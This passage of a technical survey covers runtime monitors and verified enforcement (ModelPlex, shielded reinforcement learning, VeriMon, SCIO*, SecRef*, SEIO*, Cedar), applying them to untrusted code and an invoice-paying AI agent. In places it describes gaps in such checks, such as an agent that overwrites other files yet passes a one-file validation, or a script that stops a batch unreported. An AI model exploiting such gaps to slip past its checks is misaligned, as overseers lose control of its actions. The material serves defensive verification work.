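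Let d, v and t be the values before the controller's decision, and d⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ the values after it. The decision fits the model if at least one run of *ctrl* leads from the first set of values to the second. The logic writes "at least one run of α ends with ψ" as ⟨α⟩ψ, so the condition is:

⟨ctrl⟩(d = d⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺ ∧ t ≤ ε)

A program can't evaluate this by trying every run, because `v := *` has infinitely many outcomes. The prover therefore rewrites the condition piece by piece:

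1. The choice ∪ becomes "or".
2. Each test becomes a condition joined to the rest by "and".
3. `v := *` becomes "there exists a v such that". The formula also says v = v⁺, so the prover puts the observed value v⁺ in place of v, and "there exists" disappears.
4. `t := 0` becomes t⁺ = 0. Nothing in *ctrl* changes d, so d⁺ = d.

With the robot's numbers filled in, the result is:

((d ≥ 5.5 ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ 25) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d

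Mitsch and Platzer call this a *controller monitor*. It runs before the command reaches the motors. If the software requests 20 cm per second at a distance of 6 cm, the request passes. At 5 cm it fails, and the robot stops, which is a fallback action that the proof covers. The monitor would also reject 10 cm per second at 5 cm, although the robot would cover only 2.2 cm, because the rule assumes top speed. A designer who finds this too cautious can prove safety for the rule v ≤ d/ε instead and derive a new monitor. The condition d⁺ = d prevents the software from altering the distance measurement.

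A *model monitor* compares successive sensor readings with the physics. If the robot starts 6 cm away and drives at 20 cm per second for 0.2 seconds, the equation predicts a distance of exactly 2 cm. A monitor that insisted on this would raise an alarm at every small sensor error. Bohrer and colleagues therefore test only what the safety proof needs:

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

After 0.2 seconds the controller may take another 0.02 seconds to respond, during which the robot can cover 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 cm. The test passes if the distance reading is 1.9 cm but fails if it is 0.3 cm, which could happen if somebody pushed the obstacle closer. The test also fails if 0.25 seconds have passed, whatever the distance.

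Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive readings passes its model monitor, the safety rule holds at each reading. The proof doesn't cover what happens between readings or after the next command, so they also derive a *prediction monitor*, which requires an assumed limit on how far the real motion can depart from the model. Without such a limit, no monitor can guarantee safety. If the obstacle may approach at up to 5 cm per second, for example, the gap can shrink by 0.22 × (25 + 5) = 6.6 cm in one cycle. A prediction monitor would therefore reject full speed at a gap of 6 cm, which the controller monitor allows.

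A controller monitor and a model monitor ran together in a simulation of a water tank that must not overflow. The controller monitor caught an unsafe filling command and drained the tank instead. Later, extra water flowed in although the command was safe. The controller monitor couldn't detect this, but the model monitor did at the next reading, two seconds after the extra flow began. The tank still had enough room for the fallback to work.

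The run-time monitors are small. A monitor for a car's cruise control has 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and one for a ground robot that steers around obstacles has 108. The time to evaluate a monitor grows in proportion to its length, because the prover has done the slow computation in advance. The 2014 method split the proof into branches that repeated nearly the same conditions, and it relied on an unverified program to simplify them. The 2016 version rewrote the condition in place, which reduced one monitor, for a car that obeys variable speed limits, from 2,452 operators to 163.

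### Compiling the monitor to machine code

A ModelPlex monitor is a formula about real numbers, but a robot's processor computes with machine words of limited length. VeriPhy turns the formula into a program the processor can run, in stages, each with a proof. It first builds a *sandbox*, a loop that reads the sensors, runs the untrusted controller, tests its decision, and sends either that decision or the fallback to the motors. KeYmaera X proves that this loop obeys the original safety rule.

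The next stage replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, comparing a value between 5.4 and 5.6 with 5.5 gives "unknown", which the sandbox treats as a failure. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle, a general-purpose theorem prover, that whenever the interval version returns true or false, the formula about real numbers has the same truth value. They then wrote the loop in CakeML, a functional language whose compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof, and compiled it for ARM and x64 processors.

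Several things still have to work without proof:

- the cores of Isabelle and HOL4, the prover behind CakeML, which together have about 12,000 lines of code;
- the translation of definitions from Isabelle to HOL4, which the researchers did by hand;
- the parser that reads KeYmaera X's proofs, and the solver that settles questions of real arithmetic in them;
- the separation between the untrusted controller's memory and the sandbox's memory;
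- the drivers, which must report the true distance and carry out the chosen speed.

The memory assumption is Anderson's old requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof. The assumption about drivers is probably the weakest in practice. The proof about the compiled program treats each sensor reading as exact, but the robot's laser can be off by 3 cm and detects only about 94 percent of obstacles. A margin of about 3 cm compensates for the measurement error but doesn't help with obstacles the laser misses.

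In the tests, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller was correct, and another was designed to switch to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent on the Python driver for the distance sensor, so the checks took comparatively little time. The sandbox has to finish on time because a late cycle violates the model, so it clears unused memory in every cycle instead of at unpredictable moments.

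Bohrer's project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, lists a 2019 extension to ground robots that follow waypoints. Later work rebuilt the method on constructive hybrid games, which made it more robust and widened the range of models it accepts.

### Letting a learner choose among proved actions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer actions that lead to more reward. To find out that an action is bad it normally has to try it, which is a problem if the result is a crash. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, limited what the learner can try by using ModelPlex's monitors. Their method, *justified speculative control*, repeats four steps:

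1. The model monitor tests whether the last action and the new readings fit the model.
2. If they do, the learner chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
3. If they don't, the learner chooses among all actions.
4. The system carries out the action, and the learner updates itself from the result.

As long as the model fits, the learner can choose only from permitted actions, so no mechanism has to override it. In the robot example, it can try any speed up to 25 cm per second from 20 cm away to find out which works best, but from 5 cm away it can only stop. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model monitor's check never fails, the system stays safe both during training and afterwards, when it follows what it has learned. The proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so the learner can, for instance, store its estimates in either a table or a neural network.

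The third step is surprising because it gives the learner more freedom just when something has gone wrong. But the proof that the fallback is safe depends on the same model. If the obstacle is another vehicle chasing the robot, stopping may be the worst choice. Fulton and Platzer therefore also tried replacing the monitor's yes-or-no output with a number that measures how far the observed motion is from the model. They used this number as a reward to encourage the learner to return to conditions that the model describes.

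Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple simulation of a car that keeps its distance from the one ahead. When the model matched the simulation, the learner restricted by monitors found safe behaviour sooner than the same algorithm without them. When the model did not match, the extra reward reduced the number of unsafe states but did not eliminate them. They called these experiments preliminary.

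### Shields that look several steps ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes a way to obtain a similar restriction without writing a proof. A designer states the safety rule in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until", and supplies a finite, simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then computes a *shield* that separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

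The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids every violation from then on, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in safe states.

Suppose that a tank overflows above 100 litres, that up to 2 litres flow in at each step while the valve is open, and that the valve must stay open for at least three steps. If the valve opens at 95 litres, the tank holds at most 97 litres after one step but may hold 101 after three, and the valve cannot be closed sooner. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 94 litres. A security automaton with only the rule "never above 100 litres" would allow the valve to open at 95, and halting the program later would not close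 it.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for the shield. It can come before the learner and supply a list of safe actions, much as in justified speculative control, or come after the learner and replace only unsafe actions. They also examine what conditions a shield must meet for learning algorithms that are guaranteed to reach an optimal policy to keep that guarantee. A shield placed before the learner leaves it an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions. When the shield comes after, the learner may propose one action and receive the reward for its replacement. If the trainer credits that reward to the proposed action, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. This does no harm while the shield stays in place, but it makes removing the shield after training unsafe. Penalising the unsafe proposal teaches the learner to avoid it.

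Recent work has tried to reduce the effort of supplying the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates it automatically from simulated grid worlds, and the software computes the shield once, before training. In one world the learner must cross slippery ground beside lava, and in another it must escape an opponent. Because slipping is random, the designer sets a threshold for acceptable risk. The paper compared shielded with unshielded training over five runs each and concluded that a shield computed for the worst possible opponent lets the learner concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid capture. The generated model matches the simulation because it is built from it. A physical robot has no such source for its model, so someone still has to determine properties such as how slippery the floor is.

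### What happens when the model is wrong

A proof about a model guarantees nothing about a world that behaves differently. Platzer makes this point in his *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies it to the learning methods, noting that neither shielding nor justified speculative control has any formal safety guarantee once its assumptions about the environment fail.

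ModelPlex monitors whether the model still fits the real system's behavior, so the system can detect when the guarantee no longer applies. This is an improvement over a proof whose assumptions nobody checks. However, the monitor detects a deviation only after it has begun, and only if it affects a variable that the sensors measure. The robot's monitor would detect an obstacle that moves too fast, but not one that approaches from a side without a sensor. After an alarm, the robot can still brake, but there is no proof that braking will prevent a collision.

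Later papers tried to make the guarantee depend less on a single accurate model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extended ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the true state. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* starts with several models, each with its own safety proof, and discards those that observations contradict, which helps if one of the models is right. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers learners that receive camera images. A formula about distance can't be applied to pixels, so a separate program has to locate the objects first, and the guarantee depends on that program too. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* learns a model while the system runs, so its shield can miss dangers the learner hasn't yet encountered.

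The invoice-paying assistant also relies on a model, though one without differential equations. A rule that limits its total spending assumes that the `pay` tool transfers exactly the requested amount, once. A monitor could test this assumption by comparing the bank balance before and after each payment, and block all further payments if the balance falls by twice the expected sum. Stopping payments for an hour is usually harmless, whereas a car in traffic may have no harmless action left.

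### Monitors that are themselves verified

ModelPlex's monitors compare two successive states. Many rules refer to events further back, such as "no payment without an approval of the same invoice in the previous seven days". Monitors for such rules have to store and search past events, which makes errors in the monitors more likely.

In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), Schneider, Basin, Krstić and Traytel proved a monitoring algorithm correct in Isabelle and extracted a program from it. This work grew into a tool called VeriMon. When the researchers ran the first version and two unverified monitors on the same inputs, the unverified monitors gave different answers in some cases.

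VeriMon's rules can refer to data, to the past and future, and to lengths of time. To find payments that violate the seven-day rule, it searches for matches to:

pay(i, a) ∧ ¬ONCE[0, 7 days] approve(i)

For each match, it reports the invoice i and the amount a. Its language has two main restrictions. References to the future need a time limit, since the monitor would otherwise wait for ever. And every part of a rule must have finitely many matches. "Invoice i has no approval" alone would match infinitely many invoice numbers, but here pay(i, a) first narrows them to invoices that somebody is paying. VeriMon reports violations and doesn't block them. A system that holds each payment until the verdict arrives could still use it to enforce a rule about the past. (Later projects apply temporal rules to the tool calls of language-model agents.)

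The time VeriMon takes per event has no fixed limit, because the work grows with the number of approvals in the seven-day window. A 2020 version added sums and other aggregates, and faster methods for handling time windows and combining tables, again with proofs of correctness. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) verified a method for a related logic. After each observation, the method rewrites a rule into the one that the rest of the trace has to satisfy.

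Copilot, developed for NASA, accepts a narrower set of rules because a monitor on an aircraft must always finish on time. An engineer describes streams of values in a language built on Haskell, and Copilot generates a C program that samples the sensors at regular intervals and updates every stream. The rules can refer back only a fixed number of steps and all data have a fixed size, so each update takes a bounded amount of time and memory, which the engineer can determine before the flight. Copilot could check the assistant's 5,000-euro limit, but it couldn't search for approvals among an unlimited number of invoices.

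The generator might contain errors. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (2023), Scott, Dodds and colleagues described a verifier that compares the generated C with the original description. It shows that the two start in matching states and that each update keeps them matched. The Isabelle proof of VeriMon's algorithm covers every rule in VeriMon's language, whereas Copilot's verifier must be rerun for each new monitor. But because the verifier checks the generated code, engineers can change the generator without redoing a large proof.

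## Protecting verified programs from unverified code: SCIO* and SecRef*, 2023 to 2025

A proof about a program usually assumes something about the code around it. Compilers from proof-oriented languages such as F*, Rocq and Dafny discard those assumptions, which is why the proved stack interpreter crashed when ordinary OCaml code called it. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) describes SCIO*, a compiler and linker that turn the assumptions into runtime checks. SCIO* combines the wrappers of Findler and Felleisen with a monitor like Anderson's, and F* checks a proof that the two together are sufficient.

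### What a web server assumes about its handler

The main example is a small web server, verified in F*, that calls an unverified function, the *handler*, to answer each request. The verified property is that every request gets a response. The server gives the handler the client's file descriptor (the number an operating system uses to identify an open file or connection), the request text, and a function `send` for replying.

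The *source interface* is what F* knows about the handler while it verifies the server. It contains these conditions:

- When the server calls the handler, the request is valid HTTP and nobody has answered it yet.
- `send` accepts only a valid HTTP response, and only if the request is still unanswered.
- When the handler returns, it has either written to the client or returned an error.
- While the handler runs, it opens only files in one folder and reads and closes only files that it opened itself. Only the server may write, when the handler calls `send`.

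Several of these refer to past input and output. In F*, a function's precondition can describe the trace up to the call, and its postcondition can describe the events between the call and the return.

The server's proof depends on the requirement that the handler either answer the client or return an error. If the handler returns an error, the server sends the client an HTTP 400 error. If the handler reports success, the server closes the connection without sending anything more, on the assumption that the client already has a response.

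Ordinary compilation keeps only the plain types, so the handler becomes a function that takes a descriptor, some bytes and another function, and returns success or an error. A handler that does nothing and returns success has this type. If somebody links it with the server, clients get no response, even though the proof about the server was correct.

### Which conditions become contracts

SCIO* needs checks only when the handler passes control or a value to the server, because F* has already proved what the server does. The server can therefore pass a request to the handler without a check that the request is valid, and `send` can return to the handler without a check of its result.

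The compiler puts the handler inside a wrapper. In Python it would look roughly like this:

```
def checked_handler(client, request, send):
    before = monitor.snapshot()
    result = handler(client, request, checked_send(send))
    after = monitor.snapshot()
    if client not in before.written and client in after.written:
        return result
    return Error("contract failure")
```

`checked_send` checks that the response is valid HTTP and that the request is still unanswered, then calls the real `send`. Unlike Findler and Felleisen's basic wrappers, these wrappers also read the monitor's record of past events. They need two snapshots to determine what happened during the call.

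The designer has to supply the tests, although SCIO* can find simple ones automatically. F* then requires a proof that each test is strong enough. For a condition on the handler's return, it requires two:

policy ∧ test succeeds ⇒ condition

policy ∧ result is the contract error ⇒ condition

"Policy" means that every operation during the call obeyed the access rules described below. The other requirement is that the error returned after a failed test must itself satisfy the condition, because the handler has already run and the wrapper can only replace its result with an error. "The handler answers or returns an error" meets this requirement, but "the handler always answers" could not become a contract because no test after the call can produce an answer. Andrici and colleagues also note that some assumptions have no test that is both precise and fast, so the available checks influence what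 a designer can assume.

### Why the handler also needs a special library

The condition about files can't wait until the handler returns. If the handler has read the password file and sent it over the network, a test afterwards can only report the loss. SCIO* therefore links the handler with its own input and output library, which tests every operation before performing it:

```
def secure_io(operation, argument):
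    if policy(monitor.state, operation, argument):
        return perform("handler", operation, argument)
    return Error("contract failure")
```

For the web server, the policy lets the handler open files in `/temp`, and read or close descriptors it opened. It refuses everything else. The monitor doesn't record refused operations, since they never took place.

The server calls the ordinary operations, which the monitor records without testing. Each event carries a tag that shows whether the server or the handler performed it. The tag is needed because the handler must never write to the connection itself, but the server does so whenever the running handler calls `send`. SCIO* therefore separates the policy, Π, from its specification, Σ. Π is a program that tests the handler's operations, and Σ is a logical statement about everything that may happen while the handler runs, including the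 server's writes.

The library would be useless if the handler could also call the ordinary operations directly. SCIO* uses types to prevent this, which meets Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked. In the framework, every F* function's type includes a flag for the operations the function may use. The handler's type must be valid for every value of the flag, including "no operations at all". F* would reject a handler that called an ordinary operation directly, because it would not be valid for that value. The handler can therefore use only the operations that the linker passes to it as an argument.

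The same device removes the need to verify a particular handler. The handler's type is also valid for every Σ, so F* can check the handler without reference to a specific policy. When the linker supplies a library that enforces a given Σ, the handler obeys that Σ, because it can act on the outside world only through the library.

Compilation and linking thus share an *intermediate interface*, which has the plain types of the target interface plus a guarantee that Σ holds while the handler runs. The library gives the handler this guarantee, and the contracts supply the other guarantees the server expects.

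### What the monitor remembers

The specifications refer to the whole trace, which grows for as long as the server runs. Storing it all would be wasteful, so the designer chooses a smaller record and states how it relates to the trace. The web server's monitor stores three things:

- the descriptors that the handler has opened;
- whether the current request has had a response;
- the descriptors to which somebody has written.

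F* checks that a test on this record gives a correct answer for every trace the record could represent, and that each update keeps the record accurate. Setting up the handler's contract creates four such conditions. F* proved three automatically but needed help with the one about the test for whether the handler had answered. In the same work, a library that logs operations stores only the last event, and a third example needs no record.

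The paper gives no timings. The handler runs one policy test for each operation, and each call that crosses the boundary adds at most a few more. In the web server, some of these tests search a list of descriptors, so they take longer as the list grows. The added time is probably small compared with the time a web request spends on the network and disk.

### One request through the web server

Suppose a client asks for a page, and the server knows the connection as descriptor 7.

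1. The server reads the request and checks that it is valid HTTP. The monitor records the read and notes that the request is unanswered.
2. The server calls the handler. The wrapper takes its first snapshot, in which nobody has written to 7.
3. The handler asks the library to open `/temp/index.html`. The file is in the permitted folder, so the library opens it as descriptor 9, and the monitor adds 9 to the handler's files.
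4. The handler reads from 9. The policy finds 9 in that list and allows it. An attempt to read from 7 would fail, because the server opened that connection.
5. The handler passes the page to `send`. The wrapper tests that the response is valid and that the request is unanswered. The server then writes to 7, and the monitor records the write under the server's name. If the handler calls `send` again, the test fails.
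6. The handler closes 9 and returns success. The wrapper takes its second snapshot, finds that somebody has written to 7, and passes the result to the server.

Andrici and colleagues also wrote five hostile handlers. Each fails at a different point:

| What the handler does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Returns success without answering | The test on the handler's return |
| Calls `send` with the text "hello", which is not a valid HTTP response | The test on the argument of `send` |
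| Opens `/etc/passwd` | The library's policy |
| Writes "hello" directly to the client's connection | The library's policy |
| Opens a new network socket | The library's policy |

In all these cases the server still answers the client, with error 400. The handler either returns an error itself or falsely reports success, which the wrapper replaces with an error.

SCIO* returns errors instead of stopping the program because a web server that crashed at every failed check would be easy to shut down. The specification doesn't define which page is correct for a request, so a handler can pass every check and still answer every request with the wrong page from `/temp`.

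### The guarantee for one program

Let P be the verified program, P↓ its compiled form, and C the untrusted code. C[P↓] is the two linked together, and beh(C[P↓]) is the set of its possible outcomes, where an outcome is the trace of a finished run and its final result. If ψ is the property proved about P, the soundness theorem is:

∀P, C: beh(C[P↓]) ⊆ ψ

The web server therefore responds to every request, whatever handler it is linked with. The proof is short because F* puts specifications in types. Expanding the definitions of compilation and linking shows that C[P↓] is the original program P applied to a handler of the type P requires.

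SCIO* can guarantee this because the verified server sends the missing answer itself, which a monitor that only refuses actions could not do. However, the theorem covers only runs that end. F* accepts the server and the handlers only if they terminate, and support for programs that may run forever was left for later work. Real untrusted code can loop forever, so a practical system would also need a time limit on the handler.

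The guarantee is weaker if the untrusted code runs first and calls the verified program as a library. Nobody has then proved anything about how the whole run proceeds, and the theorem guarantees only the policy's specification:

∀P, C: beh(C[P↓]) ⊆ Σ

Σ can still be useful. In the logging example, the verified program is a function that prints a message. The untrusted code can decide which operations to perform and when, but the policy allows each one only directly after a matching log entry.

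### What an attacker cannot gain

Soundness concerns one property of one program. Some security requirements compare several runs, like secrecy, or several programs. For these, SCIO* satisfies *robust relational hyperproperty preservation*, the strongest of a family of criteria for secure compilation that Abate and colleagues defined in 2019:

∀C_T ∃C_S ∀P: beh(C_T[P↓]) = beh(C_S[P])

C_T is an attacker in the target language, who faces the weak interface. C_S is an attacker in the source language, whose code has the type that the source interface demands. By the theorem, for every C_T there is a C_S that leads to exactly the same outcomes. An attacker therefore gains nothing when the specifications are lost, because code that satisfies them could have done the same.

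C_S is chosen before the program P and has to work for every P, so nobody can construct it with knowledge of P's secrets. Suppose two versions of the server differ only in a secret key, and no source attacker can make their outcomes differ. Then no target attacker can either, because the theorem guarantees a source attacker that produces the same outcomes as the target attacker against each version. This consequence is called *full abstraction*.

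The SCIO* theorem guarantees only that compilation and linking add no new leaks. If the source program leaks its key to a source attacker, the compiled program leaks it too.

This is also why the untrusted code must not read the monitor's record. The record can reveal what the server has been doing, so an attacker who could read it might learn secrets. The flag in the handler's type prevents the code from reading the record or performing input and output directly.

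The attacker can still learn something from failed checks. If `send` returns an error, for example, the handler may learn that somebody has already answered the request. Andrici and colleagues allow for this by giving source attackers the results of the same checks. The theorem then holds, but it doesn't count these results as a leak. They suggest that preventing untrusted code from catching such errors would strengthen the guarantee. For an agent, this would mean withholding the error message that the model could use to correct its mistake.

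Theorems of this kind are usually hard to prove. SCIO* makes the proof easy by constructing C_S from C_T with the same wrappers that the compiler uses. Linking C_S with P then gives the same expression as linking C_T with P↓, so their outcomes are equal.

### Sharing memory with untrusted code: SecRef*

SCIO* covers files and networks but not mutable references, which are memory cells that several parts of a program can read and change. SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to these references.

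Sharing one reference with unverified code can also expose other cells. Suppose a program stores 42 in a cell called `secret`, then gives an untrusted library a reference to a different cell, `r`, which refers to a cell containing 0. The library can access both cells it was given and keep that access. If the program later makes `r` refer to a new cell, the library can reach that one too, although the program never passed it to the library. A proof in F* that `secret` still contains 42 after a call to the library must therefore account for which cells the library could have changed. Without that information, the proof has to allow for changes to every cell.

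SecRef* labels references. A new reference is *private*, and the programmer can permanently relabel it as *shareable*. A shareable cell may refer only to other shareable cells. F* checks these rules before the program runs and rejects any attempt to pass a private reference to the library or store it in a shareable cell. The labels exist only in the proof, so they take no time or memory when the program runs.

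In return, F* can use the following fact about every call to untrusted code, where h₀ is the memory before the call and h₁ the memory afterwards:

∀r: r is private in h₀ ⇒ h₁(r) = h₀(r)

The programmer never labels `secret` as shareable, so it still contains 42. Some earlier methods protected private cells by checking or restoring them after each call, which would happen twice here because the program calls the library twice.

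The guarantee assumes that the language prevents code from forging a reference, for example by guessing a memory address. SecRef* treats every cell that the untrusted code creates as shareable, and gives the code its own versions of the operations that create, read and write cells. The types of these operations mention conditions that stay unspecified until linking, when SecRef* replaces them with concrete ones such as "this reference is shareable". The untrusted code needs no proof about labels, for much the same reason that a handler in SCIO* needs no proof about the policy.

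### Conditions on shared memory that need a check

The label doesn't indicate what a shareable cell contains. The untrusted code may have written anything there, so the program has to test any condition on the cell's contents. Andrici and colleagues illustrate this with a program that grades homework. A student submits a function that is supposed to sort a linked list in place. The grading program creates a shareable list, runs the student's function on it and stores a grade in a private cell.

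F* can prove without any runtime check that the student's function doesn't change the grade. After the function returns successfully, a contract checks that the list is sorted, contains no cycles, and has the same values as before. These checks have to go through the whole list, and the last one also needs a record of the original values. Such a contract can take much more computation than a check on one number, though here the student's function has to sort the same list.

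At runtime, SecRef* therefore checks only conditions on shareable cells and on values that the untrusted code passes to the program. F* verifies that if a check passes, its condition holds, and that the contracts only read memory. As in SCIO*, the programmer sometimes has to write the check by hand.

SecRef* has a third label, *encapsulated*, for cells that a verified function updates when untrusted code calls it. The untrusted code can't access these cells directly, but it can change them indirectly by calling the function as often as it likes. F* can still prove rules about how they change. In one example, a random-number generator counts how many numbers it has produced, and the counter's type ensures that the count never decreases. The invoice-paying assistant's limit could work the same way. A verified `pay` function could keep the total spent in an encapsulated cell that never decreases,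 and refuse any payment that would take the total above 5,000 euros. Untrusted code could call `pay` repeatedly but couldn't reset the total.

A cell with a rule such as "never decreases" can't be shareable, because nothing would make the untrusted code follow the rule when it writes to the cell.

### The scheduler

The largest example in the SecRef* work is a verified scheduler for unverified *cooperative* threads, which take turns running, each until it hands control back. Because the threads are unverified, they may interfere with the scheduler. The labels let threads exchange data through shareable cells while keeping the scheduler's private data unchanged during a thread's turn.

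A cooperative scheduler depends on each thread to return control. SecRef* treats changes to memory as the only side effect, which excludes endless loops, so F* requires a proof that even "unverified" code terminates, including the student's sorting function. Nobody would have such a proof for threads from an unknown source, so a real scheduler would have to be able to interrupt them.

Andrici and colleagues prove soundness and robust relational hyperproperty preservation for SecRef* as well. Linked code that does not satisfy the specifications therefore has no more influence over the program than code that does.

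### From F* to OCaml

In both systems, the target language is a part of F*, and the hostile handlers are F* functions with weak types. To show that this is a fair model of unverified code, the SCIO* researchers also defined a small separate language, wrote handlers in it, and translated them automatically into F*. The soundness and preservation theorems also hold for these handlers.

The web server ran as OCaml code produced by F*'s standard extraction. It answered requests from a real browser when linked with a normal handler, and the checks blocked the attacks that hostile handlers attempted. These are test results, not proofs. The theorems cover only the F* code, so everyone who relies on them also has to trust the extraction and the OCaml compiler. Agent frameworks compiled from Dafny to Python raise a similar issue. The theorems also don't cover a handler written directly in OCaml, which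 could bypass the library by calling OCaml's own file functions.

*Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) addressed the extraction step with SEIO*, which translates a subset of F* into λ_io, a small functional language with operations for opening, reading, writing and closing files. Extraction is hard to verify because one F* function can't inspect another's source code. A *metaprogram*, which runs inside the F* compiler, can inspect it, but nobody can yet prove in F* that the metaprogram works correctly.

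SEIO* gives the metaprogram as little to do as possible:

1. The metaprogram reads the program and builds a *typing derivation*, a tree that records which typing rule applies to each part.
2. F* checks that the tree describes exactly the original program. If the metaprogram has made a mistake, this check fails and extraction stops.
3. An ordinary F* function turns the tree into λ_io code. The researchers proved once that its output always behaves like the original program.

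SEIO* satisfies the same preservation theorem as SCIO*, but its target, λ_io, is a language with its own syntax and rules of execution. The step from λ_io towards OCaml is still unverified. The supported subset of F* is small and excludes general recursion and types that depend on values, although it includes refinement types. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 and later versions wrote about 80 of the more than 900 definitions in the F* development, mostly proofs of lemmas that the researchers had stated.

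SEIO* doesn't add contracts or a monitor. Andrici and colleagues want to connect it to SCIO*, but F* has only limited support for reasoning about the kind of effects SCIO* uses, and the flags in SCIO*'s types cause further difficulties. For now, the proof that SCIO*'s checks are sufficient and the proof that SEIO*'s extraction is secure remain separate.

### Code written by an agent

The example in the SEIO* paper is a verified wrapper for "unverified AI agents". The wrapper reads a file, calls an agent to perform a task on it, and reads the file again. It reports success only if a function called `validate` accepts the change. The theorem is:

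wrapper reports success ⇒ validate(first contents read, task, last contents read)

This holds for any agent in λ_io, even after extraction. However, the agents in the tests are short λ_io expressions that the researchers wrote by hand, and `validate` only checks whether the new contents equal the text of the task. The tests involved no language model, and the SCIO* and SecRef* papers don't test code from one either, so the claim that these methods apply to agent-written code is an inference from their theorems.

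The inference is reasonable, because the theorems cover all untrusted code of the right type, regardless of who wrote it. But the protection depends on which property is checked. The λ_io wrapper checks one file at the end and doesn't limit what the agent does before that, so an agent could edit that file correctly, overwrite every other file it can open, and still satisfy the theorem. If `validate` rejects the result, the wrapper reports an error but doesn't restore the file. Restricting the operations themselves would require a monitor like SCIO*'s.

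The company could verify the invoice-paying assistant's payment program in F* and treat each script the assistant writes as untrusted code. Contracts would check the amounts the script returns, and the library would check each file or network operation. The script's language would have to offer no way to reach the outside world except through the library. Python doesn't qualify because any script can import a module that opens files or sockets. The company would therefore need a restricted language or a sandbox that blocks all outside access except through the library.

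The company would also have to decide whether the verified payment program or the assistant's script starts the run. If the verified program starts it and calls the script for one step, the company can prove properties of the whole run, such as "every invoice in the batch is either paid or reported to a human". If the script starts the run and controls when the verified program is called, the theorem guarantees only that the policy is followed. The script can't make a forbidden payment, but it can stop halfway through the batch without reporting it.

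## Proving a policy beforehand and enforcing it with ordinary code: 2023 to 2026

SCIO* begins with a verified program and adds the checks that protect it. Many companies that deploy an agent have no verified program, only rules about what the agent may do. They can write those rules in a small policy language and use ordinary code to check each tool call against them. Any proofs are then about the policy or a simplified model of the code that enforces it. Amazon built its policy language Cedar this way and now offers it for controlling agents' tool calls.

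A Cedar policy permits or forbids a *principal* (whoever makes the request) to perform an *action* on a *resource*, sometimes under further conditions. For each request, a program called the *authorizer* evaluates the policies and combines the results:

allow ⇔ at least one permit policy applies ∧ no forbid policy applies

The authorizer remembers nothing between requests. If a policy depends on which team somebody belongs to, the application has to supply that information.

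### A model in Lean and an engine in Rust

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote the core of the language twice. They proved theorems about a short model in Lean, another proof-oriented language, and customers run a separate program in Rust. The model has 1,673 lines. The Rust program has 15,693, partly because it includes a parser, detailed error messages and optimisations that the model lacks. The theorems state that:

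- the authorizer refuses a request if any forbid policy applies or no permit policy does;
- the order of the policies makes no difference, and neither do duplicates;
- the authorizer can skip policies about other users and resources without changing its decision;
- if Cedar's *validator* accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error;
- every function in the model finishes.

Proofs about the validator take up 4,686 of the 5,714 lines. They matter for security because the authorizer ignores any policy that causes an error, so an error in a permit policy denies somebody access and an error in a forbid policy removes a prohibition. The validator checks for such errors in advance by comparing each policy with a *schema*, which lists the attributes that each kind of user, resource and request can have. The theorem assumes that the application's data match the schema and that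 every user and resource in question exists in those data.

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. One was a definition that ran forever on certain inputs, which the engineers noticed when they tried to prove that it always finished.

None of these theorems covers the Rust program. AWS could have compiled the Lean code to C and used that, but engineers would have found the generated code hard to debug. Tools for verifying Rust directly could not yet handle much of its standard library. The engineers chose *differential testing*, which runs both versions on the same random inputs and compares their answers:

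1. A generator makes up a schema, then users and resources that fit it, and then policies and requests that refer to them.
2. The Lean model and the Rust program each decide the request.
3. If the decisions differ, at least one version has a bug.

If the generator creates policies and data independently, most policies refer to attributes that don't exist, so the tests mainly exercise error-handling code. An improved generator still produced conditions that were simply `true` or `false` in 35.5 percent of cases. A further generator for expressions reduced this to 9.7 percent.

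AWS runs each test for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs. The Lean model takes a median of 6 microseconds per decision and the Rust program takes 10, so the model doesn't slow the tests down.

Random testing had found 21 bugs by 2024. Ten came from comparing the Rust program with the model, and eleven from testing the Rust program alone, for example by printing a policy and checking that the parser reads it back unchanged. In one case the two versions measured the length of a string differently, and the engineers dropped that function from the language. In another, the Rust program accepted a form of internet address that the model rejected. Sometimes the model was wrong. It rejected "::", a valid address, although all its theorems were true.

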